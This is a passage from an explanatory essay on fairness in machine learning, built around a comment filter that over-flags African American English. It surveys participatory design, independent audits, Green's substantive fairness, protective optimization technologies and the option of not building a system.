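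People who expect a comment filter to remove their posts may start to censor themselves. Suppose speakers of African American English write 1,000 harmless comments a month and the filter hides 200. Some of them get tired of this and write less, so the next month the group writes only 700, of which the filter hides 140. The error rate is still 20 per cent and fewer comments are hidden, but readers now miss 440 comments (140 hidden and 300 never written) instead of 200. An engineer who looks only at the filter's decisions won't notice this, but the people who stopped writing could tell her, and she could then check by counting comments over time.

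The audit is weaker evidence that communities find harms that technical tests miss. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a technical audit for comparison. The participants discussed hypothetical systems, had technical backgrounds and came from a single conference. The worksheet took every group through the same stages, which may partly explain why they agreed about where harms begin. The description of the image filter also included the phrase "documented disparities affecting queer creators and bodies", so that group knew about the main problem before it started.

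Participation can also be bad for the participants. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds. The first is work, and people already do a lot of it for machine learning unpaid, often without knowing it, as when they identify photographs to prove that they aren't robots. The second is consultation, which can become a performance if the organisers ignore what they hear. The third, which they call participation as justice, requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. They doubt that companies can easily manage this, because companies want to sell the same product in many places and such a partnership is specific to one.

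If the newspaper asks AAE speakers to correct its labels without pay, it is getting free labour from the people its filter treats worst. If it invites them to a meeting after signing the contract for the filter, their consent is a formality. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying those who take part. It also matters whether the participants could have changed the outcome. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) connects this question to Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks schemes by how much power they give participants.

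Even well-meant participation has problems. *A toolkit of dilemmas* (Domínguez Hernández and Galanos, 2023) lists lack of funding and the burden on marginalised people, who have to keep explaining their lives to developers. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) says it is often unclear what participation is supposed to achieve, and asks organisers to consider who mainly benefits.

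### Changing the decision

An accurate, well-documented model that its users helped to design can still serve a bad policy. In 2021 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, published *Beyond Debiasing*, a report by Balayn and Gürses on the European Union's plans for dealing with discrimination by AI. They argue that debiasing lets the companies that sell a system decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. They accept debiasing for a few narrow uses, but otherwise want independent audits that affected people can demand, and ways for people to challenge harmful systems and get them banned.

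The EU's AI Act, adopted three years later, still makes developers responsible for checking their own data. Independent audits would reduce the conflict of interest, but Balayn and Gürses also recommend strict limits on the use of sensitive data in audits, to protect minorities from surveillance. Those limits would make audits harder, because an auditor can't compare the filter's treatment of AAE and mainstream English without recording which dialect each comment is in.

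*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) proposes a method based on the wider view. Green calls the usual approach "formal" because it examines only the moment of decision. He argues that courts using a program that predicted reoffending perfectly would still jail a larger share of Black defendants, because discrimination has left many Black people in conditions that lead to more crime. The program would be calibrated and have equal error rates, but courts would still be punishing people for those conditions.

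Under his alternative, "substantive" fairness, reformers first ask whether the gap between groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If so, they can reduce the gap at its source, for instance with better housing and schooling. They can also reduce the harm that follows from a bad score. They ask whether an algorithm would help only after considering these reforms.

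The earlier example with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent shows what the second kind of reform does. The program wrongly rated 100 of 500 people in the first group high risk and 40 of 800 in the second. If a high-risk rating leads to jail, those 140 people are jailed needlessly, but if it leads to help with housing or transport to court, they get help they may not have needed. The false positive rates are 20 and 5 per cent in both cases, but the gap matters far less when the rating leads to help. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and that reoffending did not increase.

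The "escape" in Green's title makes the conflict between fairness criteria less harmful, though he acknowledges that it doesn't refute the theorems. It can also change which errors matter. If the support scheme has only 300 places, someone the program wrongly rates low risk may miss out on help, so false negatives become the main concern.

The newspaper could reduce the harm by hiding suspicious comments behind a "show anyway" button instead of deleting them, or by restoring them within an hour if the writer appeals. Reducing the gap at its source would help less here. The filter wrongly flags harmless comments, so the newspaper needs better labels more than different behaviour from its readers.

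### Working against a system from outside

All these reforms need cooperation from whoever runs the system. In *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) doubt that companies always have a reason to cooperate, and note that equal treatment may not be what people need. If a taxi app pays all its drivers too little, paying them equally won't help much.

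*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) proposes "protective optimization technologies", tools that let affected people change a system's behaviour by changing its inputs. One of its cases is Waze, a navigation app that sent drivers through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, when the nearby highway was busy. The researchers calculated which streets the town should slow down, for example with speed bumps. They estimated that, without any changes, Waze would start sending drivers through Leonia when highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles an hour. If the town could increase travel times on its streets by up to 75 per cent, Waze would do so only when highway traffic slowed to 19 miles an hour. But the cars would probably go through another town instead, and Leonia's residents would also have slower journeys.

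The other case is a simulated bank whose model wrongly refused loans to people with little money in their accounts. Volunteers with similar profiles took out loans and repaid them so that the model would learn from their loans. Adding ten such loans to a training set of 800 reduced wrongful refusals in the target group by nine, or by seven when other customers also took out loans. The model also approved more people who couldn't repay, which hurts the bank and could hurt the borrowers.

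AAE speakers could use a program that rewords their comments until the filter lets them through, much as job applicants already use software to get their CVs past automated screening. But they would have to give up their own dialect to be heard, and people who write abuse could use the same program. Kulynych and colleagues warn that if both sides keep adapting, the people with the most money and knowledge are likely to win. These tools are therefore a last resort for people whom a company ignores.

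### Not building the system

EDRi's *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, a summary of the report, argues that some systems should not be used no matter how well they perform. The argument is most convincing when the task itself is the problem. A program that labels people criminals by their faces would be unacceptable even if its error rates were equal for every group. Pranav and colleagues likewise want developers to ask whether to build a system before asking how.

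If the newspaper gets few enough comments, it could have people moderate them all instead of using a filter. A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each comment can read 1,000 in a little over eight hours. A platform with five million comments a day would need more than 5,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and reading abuse all day can damage their health. Human moderators may also misread AAE, as many annotators did. If the newspaper stopped moderating, AAE speakers would no longer have harmless comments removed, but they would also be exposed to any abuse aimed at them.

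### Measurement and partial fixes

Defenders of debiasing can reply that the alternatives also depend on measuring bias. A model card without error rates for each group would be nearly useless, and independent auditors need something to measure. Kulynych and colleagues judged their loan experiment by the number of wrongful refusals in one group. Green reserves formal fairness measures for cases where no social hierarchy is at stake, and credits statistical studies with supporting campaigns against police stop-and-frisk searches. Choosing what to measure still takes judgement, and the people affected can help with that.

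Partial fixes also help people now. If speakers of African American English write 500 harmless comments a month and a new moderation policy takes two years to negotiate, cutting the share hidden from 20 to 4 per cent would let 1,920 more of those comments appear in the meantime.

Green argues that a partial fix can prolong a bad policy, because risk scores make jailing people before trial look legitimate and so get in the way of alternatives. Whether they do is a factual question, and it matters most when reform is otherwise likely. Suppose a court wrongly jails 100 people a year, a better program would cut this to 60, and abolishing most detention would cut it to 10. If abolition has an 80 per cent chance of passing without the program, the expected number of people wrongly jailed each year is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. The program makes things worse only if it lowers that chance below 64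 per cent. If abolition had just a 30 per cent chance without the program, the expected number would be 73, so the program would be worth having even if it ended all hope of abolition.
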